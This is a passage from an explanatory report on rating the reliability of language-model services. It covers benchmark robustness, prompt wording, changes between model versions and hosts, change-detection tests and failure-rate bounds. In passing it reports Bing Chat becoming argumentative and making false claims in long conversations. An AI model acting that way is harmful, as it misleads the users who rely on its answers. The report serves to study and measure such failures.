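Most agents were almost perfectly robust to faults and format changes, but the fault test was milder than the published procedure suggests. That procedure injects a fault into 20% of tool calls. In the accompanying code, the software around the tool then retries up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail in about a tenth of cases, so the agent would see a fault in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that made ten calls would have about an 81% chance of seeing none. The format changes were also limited, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice.

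On predictability, newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not always at identifying which tasks they had failed. This second ability, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the tracker, with 80.0% accuracy, had a discrimination score of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not help decide which results to accept.

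Recent models broke fewer safety rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a financial error, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount. These results depend on using GPT-4o, an older model, as the judge.

### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The study's main finding is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The study defines reliability as the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. This average is not a probability of failure-free operation, so an engineer could not use it to calculate how often a larger system will fail.

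Part of the lag follows from how the study defines consistency. When a model that always fails a task starts to succeed half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the model always succeeds. The least accurate agent in the tracker, with a success rate of 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition deliberately because they wanted metrics that would not rise automatically with accuracy. But pass^k is the more relevant measure for a buyer who needs a task done correctly every time, and it rose a great deal between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5.

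They list other limits themselves. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each model ran inside only one agent program per benchmark. Other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics. Temperature zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their makers' defaults and are harder to compare with the rest. The tested models also predate the leading ones of late 2026.

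Separate reliability metrics are useful until accuracy is nearly perfect, because two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. A model that fails a known set of tasks is easier to debug and safeguard than one that fails unpredictably. One objection is that these metrics are redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can correctly report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder.

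Whether a model's failures are all on the same tasks matters more when tasks are repeated many times. At 99% accuracy, the chance of passing all five runs of a task (pass^5) is 99% if the model always fails the same tasks and 95% if it fails every task equally often. Many users could ignore that gap. Over 100 runs, the figures are 99% and 37%. At 99.999% accuracy, both figures would be at least 99% even over 1,000 runs, so the distinction would hardly matter.

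Rabanser and colleagues suggest that for agents working alone where the stakes are high, reliability stops being a separate concern once accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They don't believe a straight-line projection of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their data can't show whether they are right, since no agent in the study came close to 99% accuracy.

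### Wording as an operating condition

For most services, exact repeats of a prompt occur mainly in testing, because customers with the same problem describe it in different ways, with typos, abbreviations and missing details. Wording is therefore an operating condition for a model that the public uses, like temperature for a chip. A company whose own software writes every prompt can instead test several wordings and use only the best one.

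The best-known measurement is now mainly of historical interest. Zhao reports that Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, with prompts that contained a few worked examples. Changing the format of the prompt but not its meaning changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The format could also affect which of two models looked better.

The Princeton study covers newer models. It divides each agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and this ratio ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across the 15 agents. GPT-4o reworded the tasks, with instructions to imitate how real people type. For example, it changed a formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower to "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

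GPT-5.2 scored 0.872 on τ-bench, so its accuracy fell from 60.3% to about 53%. With so few tasks, chance could explain the drop. GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 on τ-bench and averaged 0.95 over both benchmarks, so its GAIA score must have been about 0.90, a fall in accuracy from 62.8% to about 57%. Several other models also lost more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little damage on τ-bench, where an agent has few valid actions to choose from, but can lead to a completely different web search on GAIA.

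These figures aren't directly comparable with the 76 points, which were the gap between the best and worst formats, because Princeton's ratio compares averages. If rewording broke three tasks and fixed three others, the score would be a perfect 1, though six outcomes had changed. The score also can't exceed 1, so it doesn't show any improvement. Claude 3 Haiku also scored 1.000 for prompt robustness on τ-bench, while failing about 80% of its runs.

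A rewording can also change the request by accident. In one of the paper's examples, the rewording turns a traveller's three checked bags into "a few bags with me", three in total. An agent that took these for hand luggage would be marked wrong, although the mistake was arguably in the rewording. The example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, but any automatic rewording needs to be checked for changes in meaning.

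### Local probabilistic robustness

Neither the worst format nor an average over invented rewordings tells a user how often wording will cause a failure. For that, an assessor needs to know how often people really use each wording. Zhao calls the resulting measure local probabilistic robustness. It is the probability that the model succeeds on one request, over the ways a particular group of users phrases it:

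local probabilistic robustness = Σ K(w | d) · s(w)

Here d is the request, K(w | d) is the share of these users who express it in wording w, and s(w) is the chance that the model succeeds with that wording.

Suppose customers of two shops want to return a damaged item, and that their messages fall into three types.

| Type of message | Model's failure rate | Share at shop A | Share at shop B |
|---|---|---|---|
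| Full sentences | 1% | 70% | 30% |
| Short, with abbreviations | 4% | 25% | 30% |
| Two languages mixed | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| All messages | | 3.7% fail | 17.5% fail |

The model's local probabilistic robustness is 96.3% at shop A and 82.5% at shop B, so its failure rates are 3.7% and 17.5%. A benchmark that used only full sentences would give a failure rate of 1% for both shops. A test that weighted the three types equally would give 15%, which is wrong for both.

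The shares are difficult to find. Zhao suggests using records of how people edit their requests, naturally occurring alternatives, and experiments that ask people to express a given need. An assessor also has to check that each variation makes the same request, which text similarity scores can't establish. If the shares remain uncertain, the assessor can look for the worst case among plausible shares. If shop A knew only that mixed-language messages were at most 10% of the total, the failure rate could be no higher than 7.6%, which would occur if all the remaining messages were in the abbreviated style.

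Zhao warns against counting the effect of wording twice. If shop A judged a random sample of its real conversations, the results would already include the effect of its customers' wordings, and adding a separate penalty for wording would make the estimate too high. But a maker has to test before it knows who the users will be, so it needs some way to convert its results.

### Whether conversion factors could exist

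A language model developer could try to publish conversion factors, like those in component standards, for wording, context length (how much text the model has to take into account) and language.

Chip makers use the Arrhenius equation to convert a failure rate measured at one temperature to a rate at another temperature. No comparable law links a model's error rate to the wording of its prompts, and wording has no unit of measurement. The Princeton team defined mild, medium, strong and naturalistic rewordings, but these are instructions to the model that writes them, and there is no rule for how many times worse "strong" should be than "mild".

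Context length has a unit, so a developer could measure error rates at several lengths and draw a curve. The curve might not hold for lengths or tasks outside the test. Finding one name in a long contract is a different task from comparing all its clauses, and extra pages could easily affect the two differently.

Sometimes a limit is more practical than a factor. Rabanser and colleagues note that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat became argumentative and made false claims in long conversations, and that Microsoft responded by capping conversation length. The cap works like the maximum voltage on a chip's datasheet, beyond which the published figures don't apply.

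A factor doesn't need a law of physics behind it, though the military handbook's quality factors, which had none, were among its weakest parts. Pan and colleagues cite a study by Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) that comes close to a fitted factor for conversations. It uses a statistical model of how many turns pass before a language model under adversarial pressure contradicts itself, and finds that abrupt changes of meaning sharply raise the risk. Such a statistical model can give useful warnings within the kind of conversation it was fitted to. Using it elsewhere would repeat the handbook's mistake of extrapolating from old memory chips to much larger ones.

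The evidence on wording counts against using a single factor. GPT-5.5 lost none of its successes to rewording on τ-bench but about a tenth of them on GAIA. It also matters whether the factor applies to successes or to failures. On GAIA, keeping 90% of successes raised GPT-5.5's failure rate from about 37% to 43%, a factor of 1.2. If a model with 99% accuracy also kept 90% of its successes, its failure rate would rise from 1% to 10.9%, a factor of 11. A maker would have to show whether the share of successes kept or the increase in the failure rate, if either, stays constant from task to task. A single factor for language has the same problem, since the gap between languages is larger for some kinds of work than for others.

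Tool faults look more promising. For most models, robustness to faults and to format changes stayed fairly stable across GAIA's three difficulty levels, so a single factor might work for both easy and hard tasks. But faults were rare in that test and scores were near the maximum, so there was little variation to detect.

Even if each factor is accurate on its own, multiplying them might not give the right failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests, rewording raises this to 4%, and a long context raises it to 6%. Multiplying the factors of 2 and 3 gives 12% for a reworded request in a long context. But if rewording and length act independently, they will break mostly different requests, and the failure rate will be about 8%. If length also breaks every request that rewording breaks, the rate will be 6%. It could also exceed 12% if a long context makes the model much more sensitive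 to unusual phrasing. The separate measurements for rewording and length are consistent with all of these rates.

The Princeton study compared rewording, faults and format changes with the baseline one at a time, so it can't show whether their effects multiply. That would require testing the conditions together. Testing every combination of five conditions, each either present or absent, would take 32 versions of the benchmark. Pan and colleagues recommend experimental designs that cover only selected combinations, which would need fewer versions but could miss an interaction outside the selection.

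Pan and colleagues also recommend accelerated testing for AI systems, by running more tasks, using more difficult inputs, or creating harsher conditions such as faulty tools. Running more tasks needs no conversion factor if exposure is measured in tasks, because a thousand independent tasks provide the same evidence whether they take a day or a year. Tests with difficult inputs or harsher conditions need a conversion factor to estimate the failure rate in normal use. They propose these tests mostly to see how a system degrades and whether it detects and recovers from failures.

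Zhao describes importance sampling, a way to test difficult inputs more often and still estimate the failure rate in normal use. It replaces the missing law with known frequencies. Shop A could run 1,000 tests and use mixed-language messages for half of them, although they make up only 5% of its traffic. Each failure on such a message would then count as a tenth of a failure. At a failure rate of 40%, the 500 tests would produce about 200 failures, which count as 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. This is the same contribution as in the table, but 500 tests measure it much more precisely than the 50 such messages in an ordinary sample of 1,000. The method still depends on the 5% figure, which has to come from the shop's own records.

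## Changes between versions and in the running service

A failure rate that a company measures in March describes the service as it ran in March. When chip makers plan to change a part or the process that produces it, their rule is to tell customers first. JEDEC's *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025), known as J-STD-046, is the current standard for these notices. Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)* commits the company to announcing major changes that affect a part's form, fit or function, or worsen its quality or reliability. Each notice describes the change, gives the reason for it and lists the affected parts.

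Customers also get time to react. Altera's *Quality Policies* set a minimum of 90 days' notice and require an assessment of whether the change harms reliability. NXP's *change management and customer communication* sets the same 90 days and treats a customer who doesn't acknowledge the notice within 30 days as having accepted the change. When NXP discontinues a part, customers can ask for final deliveries up to 12 months after the notice takes effect. This lets them stock up on a part whose failure rate they know, which they can't do with a language model that runs only on its provider's servers.

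### What can change under one model name

The weights change when a provider trains a model further or replaces it with another. The software and hardware that run the model can change while the weights stay the same. The filters that block certain requests or answers can also change, and so can the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider or company puts before every conversation. Users may also start asking for different things, which changes the failure rate even though the service is the same. A new judge can change the measured failure rate when nothing else has changed.

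A company that keeps its old test requests and the model's answers to them can separate some of these causes. If a new judge finds more failures in the old answers than the old judge did, the change of judge accounts for at least part of the rise. If the old judge finds more failures when the company reruns the old requests, something in the service has changed. If the model does as well as before on the old requests but worse on this month's, the users' requests have changed. To separate the effect of the weights from that of everything around them, the company would have to run the weights itself, which is possible only if the maker has published them.

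Changes to system prompts have caused some well-known incidents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three from 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changes between versions, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The versions were separately dated, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's behavior, not that anyone made the update secretly. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4. The first two rows come from the paper's breakdown of its test on prime numbers, where overall accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

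| GPT-4's task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising primes | 98% | 2% |
| Recognising composite numbers | 70% | almost 100% |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Questions that need several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The first version of the paper tested only primes, so it showed only the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version's 70% in the table comes from a different set of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew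 theirs at random, so many would have been even or divisible by 3 or 5. The March version could probably recognise these and guessed on the rest.

Their objection is even stronger for the code. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped the programs from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June code was better than the March code. Formatting may also explain much of the large gain on search questions, since the surrounding program could not read some of the March version's correct answers.

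For a reliability datasheet, however, a change in output format can be as serious as a loss of ability. A company that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have seen the failure rate rise from 48% to 90%. The chip makers' rule would have counted this as a change of form or fit, so the supplier would have had to announce it even though the model's function had improved.

Some of the differences between two versions would also appear between two runs of one version. Chen and colleagues checked this on an opinion survey. Between the March and June versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

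### The same weights on different hosts

Any company can host a model whose weights are public, so comparing hosts shows how serving alone can affect performance. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test by Artificial Analysis of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On a mathematics competition, most hosts had a median score of 93.3%, but Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, 36.7%. Azure's failure rate was three times that of the best hosts. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of the serving software, which ignored the setting for reasoning effort. Five days after Willison's first report, Azure's score had risen to 93.3%.

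Later comparisons found similar gaps. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that one model's accuracy differed by tens of percentage points between hosts on the harder tasks. Prices differed by up to 8.8 times, and the more expensive hosts were faster but no more accurate. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts set different limits on how much text the same model can take in, so a document that fits on one host may be too long for another.

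*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that replacing only the serving software often moved accuracy by several points. This rarely changed which model scored highest, because the gaps between models were usually larger. In many cases, the share of answers that changed was larger than the change in accuracy, because some answers became right while others became wrong. Two hosts with the same failure rate can therefore fail on different requests.

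Moonshot AI, the maker of the open model Kimi, traced many complaints about odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, so it began to enforce the right ones on its own service. It later found widespread differences between that service and those of other hosts. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a set of tests for hosts, including long mathematics problems that reveal faults short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Buyers do roughly the same kind of testing when a second factory starts making a familiar chip, checking the new parts against the old ones.

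### Three faults at Anthropic

Faults in a maker's own service can also make a model's answers worse. In August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September.

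In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes Anthropic's statement at the time that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This rules out deliberate savings at users' expense, which some had suspected, but not accidents. A user who gets a wrong answer can't tell whether the cause was deliberate or accidental.

### Testing whether a model is still the same

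A statistical test can show that a service has changed without anyone judging whether its answers are right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as the published weights and a host. Two answers are similar if they have the same characters in the same positions. The test calculates

distance = similarity within batch 1 + similarity within batch 2 − 2 · similarity between the batches

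where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both batches come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the batches many times and recalculate it each time.

Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits, which saves memory. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77%. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one provider's address for one model. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One host's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine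 hosts, whose endpoints all passed. The company did not see the results before publication.)

The distance is a poor guide to the failure rate. On a programming benchmark, it explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify that the reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

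Continuous monitoring needs a cheaper test. One option is to track the model's highest next-token probabilities, which some providers include in their replies. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the average probabilities from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year.

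The 189 endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years and changed on average 0.86 times a year each. The rate was 2.2 a year at the host Fireworks and zero at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years. For OpenAI, the chip makers' formula gives a 90% upper confidence bound of 0.33 changes a year. The team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

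In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method for the many services that don't reveal probabilities. It looks for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, the model then sometimes writes one word and sometimes the other, and even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight of them. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these changes redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

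Both methods are far more sensitive than is necessary for a datasheet. The first can detect a single step of further training, which may have no effect on the failure rate. One of its 37 alarms probably came from a superficial change in how a host converted tokens into text. An alarm is a good reason to rerun an accuracy test, but it can't replace the test.

### What providers promise

Most providers offer dated versions of their models, which are supposed to stay the same, and some evidence suggests that they do. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. They did detect a change in GPT-4o on Azure in the same months, so identifying a service may require naming the host as well as the model.

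Dated versions also last longer than they used to. In 2023, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized OpenAI for keeping them only a few months before requiring developers to update. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was still running 16 months later.

The rules for using a dated model version can change even if its weights do not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens made through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Any program that requested a one-token "yes" or "no" that way would have stopped working within the hour. Chauvin and colleagues noticed the change because their method requests a single token.

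Cloud companies commonly guarantee uptime, the share of time a service responds. An uptime guarantee would not have covered Anthropic's three faults, because the affected users still got answers. A guarantee of correctness would have to specify the requests, the judge, the highest acceptable failure rate and a test that both sides accept. Such a test already exists for open models. A customer could ask a host to keep its scores on Moonshot's tests within a stated margin of Moonshot's own. That guarantee would cover the host's serving errors but not failures that come with the weights.

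### How many tasks it takes to see a decline

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, so that its failure rate rises from 5% to 7%. A company that tests each version on its own random sample of tasks needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the comparisons in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The result is about 2,200 tasks for each version. With 200 tasks for each, the company would have only about a 13% chance of noticing.

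Smaller changes take many more tasks to detect. If a fault like Anthropic's affected 16% of requests and raised their failure rate from 5% to 15%, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 6.6%. Detecting that would take about 3,300 tasks per version, all run while the fault was at its peak. For rarer failures, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 tasks per version.

Running both versions on the same tasks usually helps, because tasks with the same result under both versions drop out of the comparison. The number of tasks then depends on how many results change:

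n ≈ 7.84 · (newly wrong + newly right) / (newly wrong − newly right)²

The table applies this to the fall from 95% to 93%.

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | about 390 |
| 3% | 1% | about 780 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,180 |
| 6.65% | 4.65% | about 2,200 |

In the last row, the two versions' failures are unrelated, so testing both on the same tasks brings no advantage. Run-to-run variation moves results closer to this case, because it makes some tasks switch from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

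GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by 4.5 points between two versions, or about 15 of 340 questions. If the versions had answered different questions, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. But they answered the same questions, and only 12.2% of the answers changed, or about 41. Even if all 41 switched between right and wrong, about 28 became wrong and 13 became right, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time.

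A company that ran such a test every day and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm each time would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the service never changed. Zhao therefore wants monitoring rules that take repeated decisions into account. Cost can also be an obstacle to frequent testing, at least for volunteers. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a volunteer project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

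### How much evidence carries over to a new version

When a provider replaces a model, its customers usually have a record of the old version and some reason to think the new one is better. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) studied the same situation for ordinary software, where an operator replaces a system with one that seems better.

Suppose the old version's record makes an assessor 95% sure that it fails on at most 1% of requests, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version can exceed 1% only if the old one already did or if the new one is worse. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the 1% limit. More data on the old version would raise this figure to at most 90%. Anyone who needs to be 95% sure has to test the new version or find better grounds for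 believing it is no worse.

A higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a new version will be no worse on a customer's own requests. The June version of GPT-4 was better at search questions but worse on the medical exam, so a customer who used it only for medical questions would have been wrong to expect an improvement.

Evaluators can reuse a verdict on the old version's answer if the new version gives the same answer to the same question and the correct answer hasn't changed. Suppose a company has 10,000 judged answers from the old version, and 12.2% of the answers change, as on the medical exam. Experts then have to judge only 1,220 new answers to get the new version's failure rate on all 10,000 questions. This works for answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, categories and multiple-choice letters. Two versions rarely write the same paragraph, so free text needs judging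 again.

### What should void a datasheet

Zhao recommends that a reliability claim list the changes that require a new assessment and set a review date that applies even if nothing changes. As the table shows, some figures remain useful after some changes.

| Event | What remains usable | What someone has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains or replaces the weights, or redirects the name to another model | Verdicts on answers that have not changed | All failure rates |
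| The host changes its serving software, hardware, number precision or sampling settings | The failure rates, if a large enough fixed test shows no decline | The fixed test first, then any rates that it puts in doubt |
| Someone changes the system prompt, filters, document search or tools | Failure rates for tasks that the change demonstrably leaves alone | The rest |
| Users ask for different things | The failure rate for each kind of request, if the requests within it are still similar | The weighting, plus tests for new kinds of request |
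| The judge or the scoring rules change | The saved answers | The verdicts on them |

A chip maker can often work out beforehand whether a change will affect a part's function or reliability, and needs to announce only the changes that do. A model's provider usually can't predict which answers a change will affect, so it would have to rerun the tests to know whether the old figures still hold.

A datasheet needs a review date because customers don't hear about every change. At the average rate in the 2025 monitoring study, an endpoint would go about 14 months between detectable changes. If changes arrived at random at that rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the service changed before a review at six months. At Fireworks' rate, the chance would be about two in three.

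## How much testing supports an estimate or only a bound

When a change invalidates a model's failure rates, someone has to test the model again, and the number of tests needed depends on how often it fails. If it fails on 5% of tasks, a few hundred tests give a usable estimate. If it fails on one task in 100,000, a few hundred tests will almost certainly all succeed, which shows only that the failure rate is below some value.

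### When failures are too rare to estimate

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mostly on the number of failures observed. With k failures, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1/√k of the estimate, or 10% for 100 failures. Getting 100 failures takes about 2,000 tests if a model fails on 5% of tasks, and about 100,000 if it fails on 0.1%.

The table shows some possible results of a test with 1,000 independent tasks.

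| Failures in 1,000 tasks | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper confidence bound | Bound divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 11.7% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 4.7 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | none |

Whether a test supports an estimate or only a bound depends on how many failures it produces, with no sharp line between the two. Ten failures probably give an estimate good enough for planning. With one failure, the true rate could plausibly be almost five times the estimate. With no failures, only the bound is worth publishing.

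The bound for a test without failures is easy to derive. If the true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance that all n tasks succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The bound is about 1% after 300 tests and about 0.1% after 3,000. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.92 for 60%, the level chip makers usually choose. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3.

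As with chips, the bound depends more on the size of the test than on the quality of the model. A perfect model would get a bound of 0.3% from 1,000 tests, and a model that fails on one task in 5,000 would get the same bound 82% of the time. A failure-free record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than it may seem. If we treat all failure rates as equally likely before testing, the chance that n straight successes will be followed by another n is only about one half.

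### Failure-free tests for each safety level

The safety standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for safety functions. For systems that act only on demand, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of failure on demand. An annex to part 7, which Daniels and Tudor reprint, lists how many demands existing software must have handled without failure to qualify for each level.

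| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Applying the rule of three to the strict end of each range gives these numbers. About 30 demands would show that a failure probability is below 10%, but the annex specifies 300, which shows that it is below 1%. Littlewood and Strigini criticise the table for using two-sided intervals, since nobody needs assurance that a failure rate is above some value, but the table's counts match the one-sided formula.

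The annex is guidance, not a requirement. For systems that run continuously, it counts hours instead of demands. Level 4 at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

A language model can complete 3,000 tasks quickly, but someone has to judge the answers. If an expert needs five minutes for each, 3,000 answers take 250 hours. The 300,000 answers for level 4 take 25,000 hours, about 14 years of full-time work. An automatic judge is much faster, but if it wrongly flags one correct answer in 1,000, it would report about 300 failures among 300,000 correct answers.

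### Testing a billing service

The billing service in Zhao's example is acceptable only if the 95% upper confidence bound on severe failures is below 2.5% of conversations. If no conversation fails, the company needs the smallest n for which 0.975^n is at most 5%, which is 119. To allow for one failure, it has to include the chance of exactly one:

0.975^n + n · 0.025 · 0.975^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n is now 188. A plan that allows for two failures takes 250 conversations.

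The company has to choose one of these plans before it starts. Suppose it instead tests 119 conversations, continues to 188 if any fail, and continues to 250 if more than one has failed by then. At each stage, it accepts the service if the total number of failures is within the limit for that number of conversations. A service with a true severe failure rate of 2.5% would have about a 9% chance of acceptance, although each stage on its own limits that chance to 5%.

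Small tests also reject many good services. If a service's true rate is 1%, well within the limit, it has only a 30% chance of completing 119 conversations without a severe failure. With about 525 conversations and up to seven failures allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 84%, while a service with a true rate of 2.5% still has no more than a 5% chance. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The confidence level limits only the consumer's risk, so a company that also wants to reduce the producer's risk needs a larger test.

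Zhao also gives an invented result that fails the criterion. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, below the 2.5% limit, but the upper bound is 2.9%. About 12 failures in 670 conversations would produce these figures. The result fails because there is too little evidence that the true rate is below 2.5%, not because the rate has been shown to exceed it. If failures continued at the same rate, the company would need about 1,400 conversations in total to bring the bound below 2.5%.

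The company might prefer to fix the causes of the 12 failures. Daniels and Tudor point out that this restarts the count, because the earlier results describe the old version. Fixing ten failures leaves a program with no known defects, but that isn't the same evidence as a test in which nothing failed. The company would also need to test the service on new conversations, since it has just adjusted it to handle the old ones.

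### The limits found in 1993

Testing becomes impractical at failure rates far higher than those aviation authorities ask for. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would need 114 years to expect a single failure, and one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

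Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how that rate fell as testers removed bugs. For one program in an experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, the same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

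One of Butler and Finelli's calculations is more encouraging for language models. If each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating the target takes over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 32 years for one that handles one an hour and 16 days for one that handles one a month. A system that receives fewer inputs needs fewer tests to represent each hour of operation. Butler and Finelli found this of little help for flight controls, which are fast and can't be slowed down. A language model that gets a few requests a day from each user is closer to the slow systems, and its maker can run thousands of tests at once.

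They add that a tester must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Checking answers is the main obstacle for language models. A provider could probably collect 3 billion answers from a popular service, enough for a bound of one in a billion if all were correct, but no expert could check them all.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In 2022 they still held that nobody can demonstrate some levels of reliability before a system enters service, and they expected this to remain true. More modest levels can be demonstrated. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the rule of three, demonstrating a bound of 10⁻³ takes 3,000 failure-free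 demands at 95% confidence or 4,600 at 99%.

The target could be this modest because the reactor had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system that did not depend on the software. A company could use a language model in the same way, with a reliability requirement low enough to test and a separate safeguard to catch the remaining failures.

### Error bars for benchmark scores

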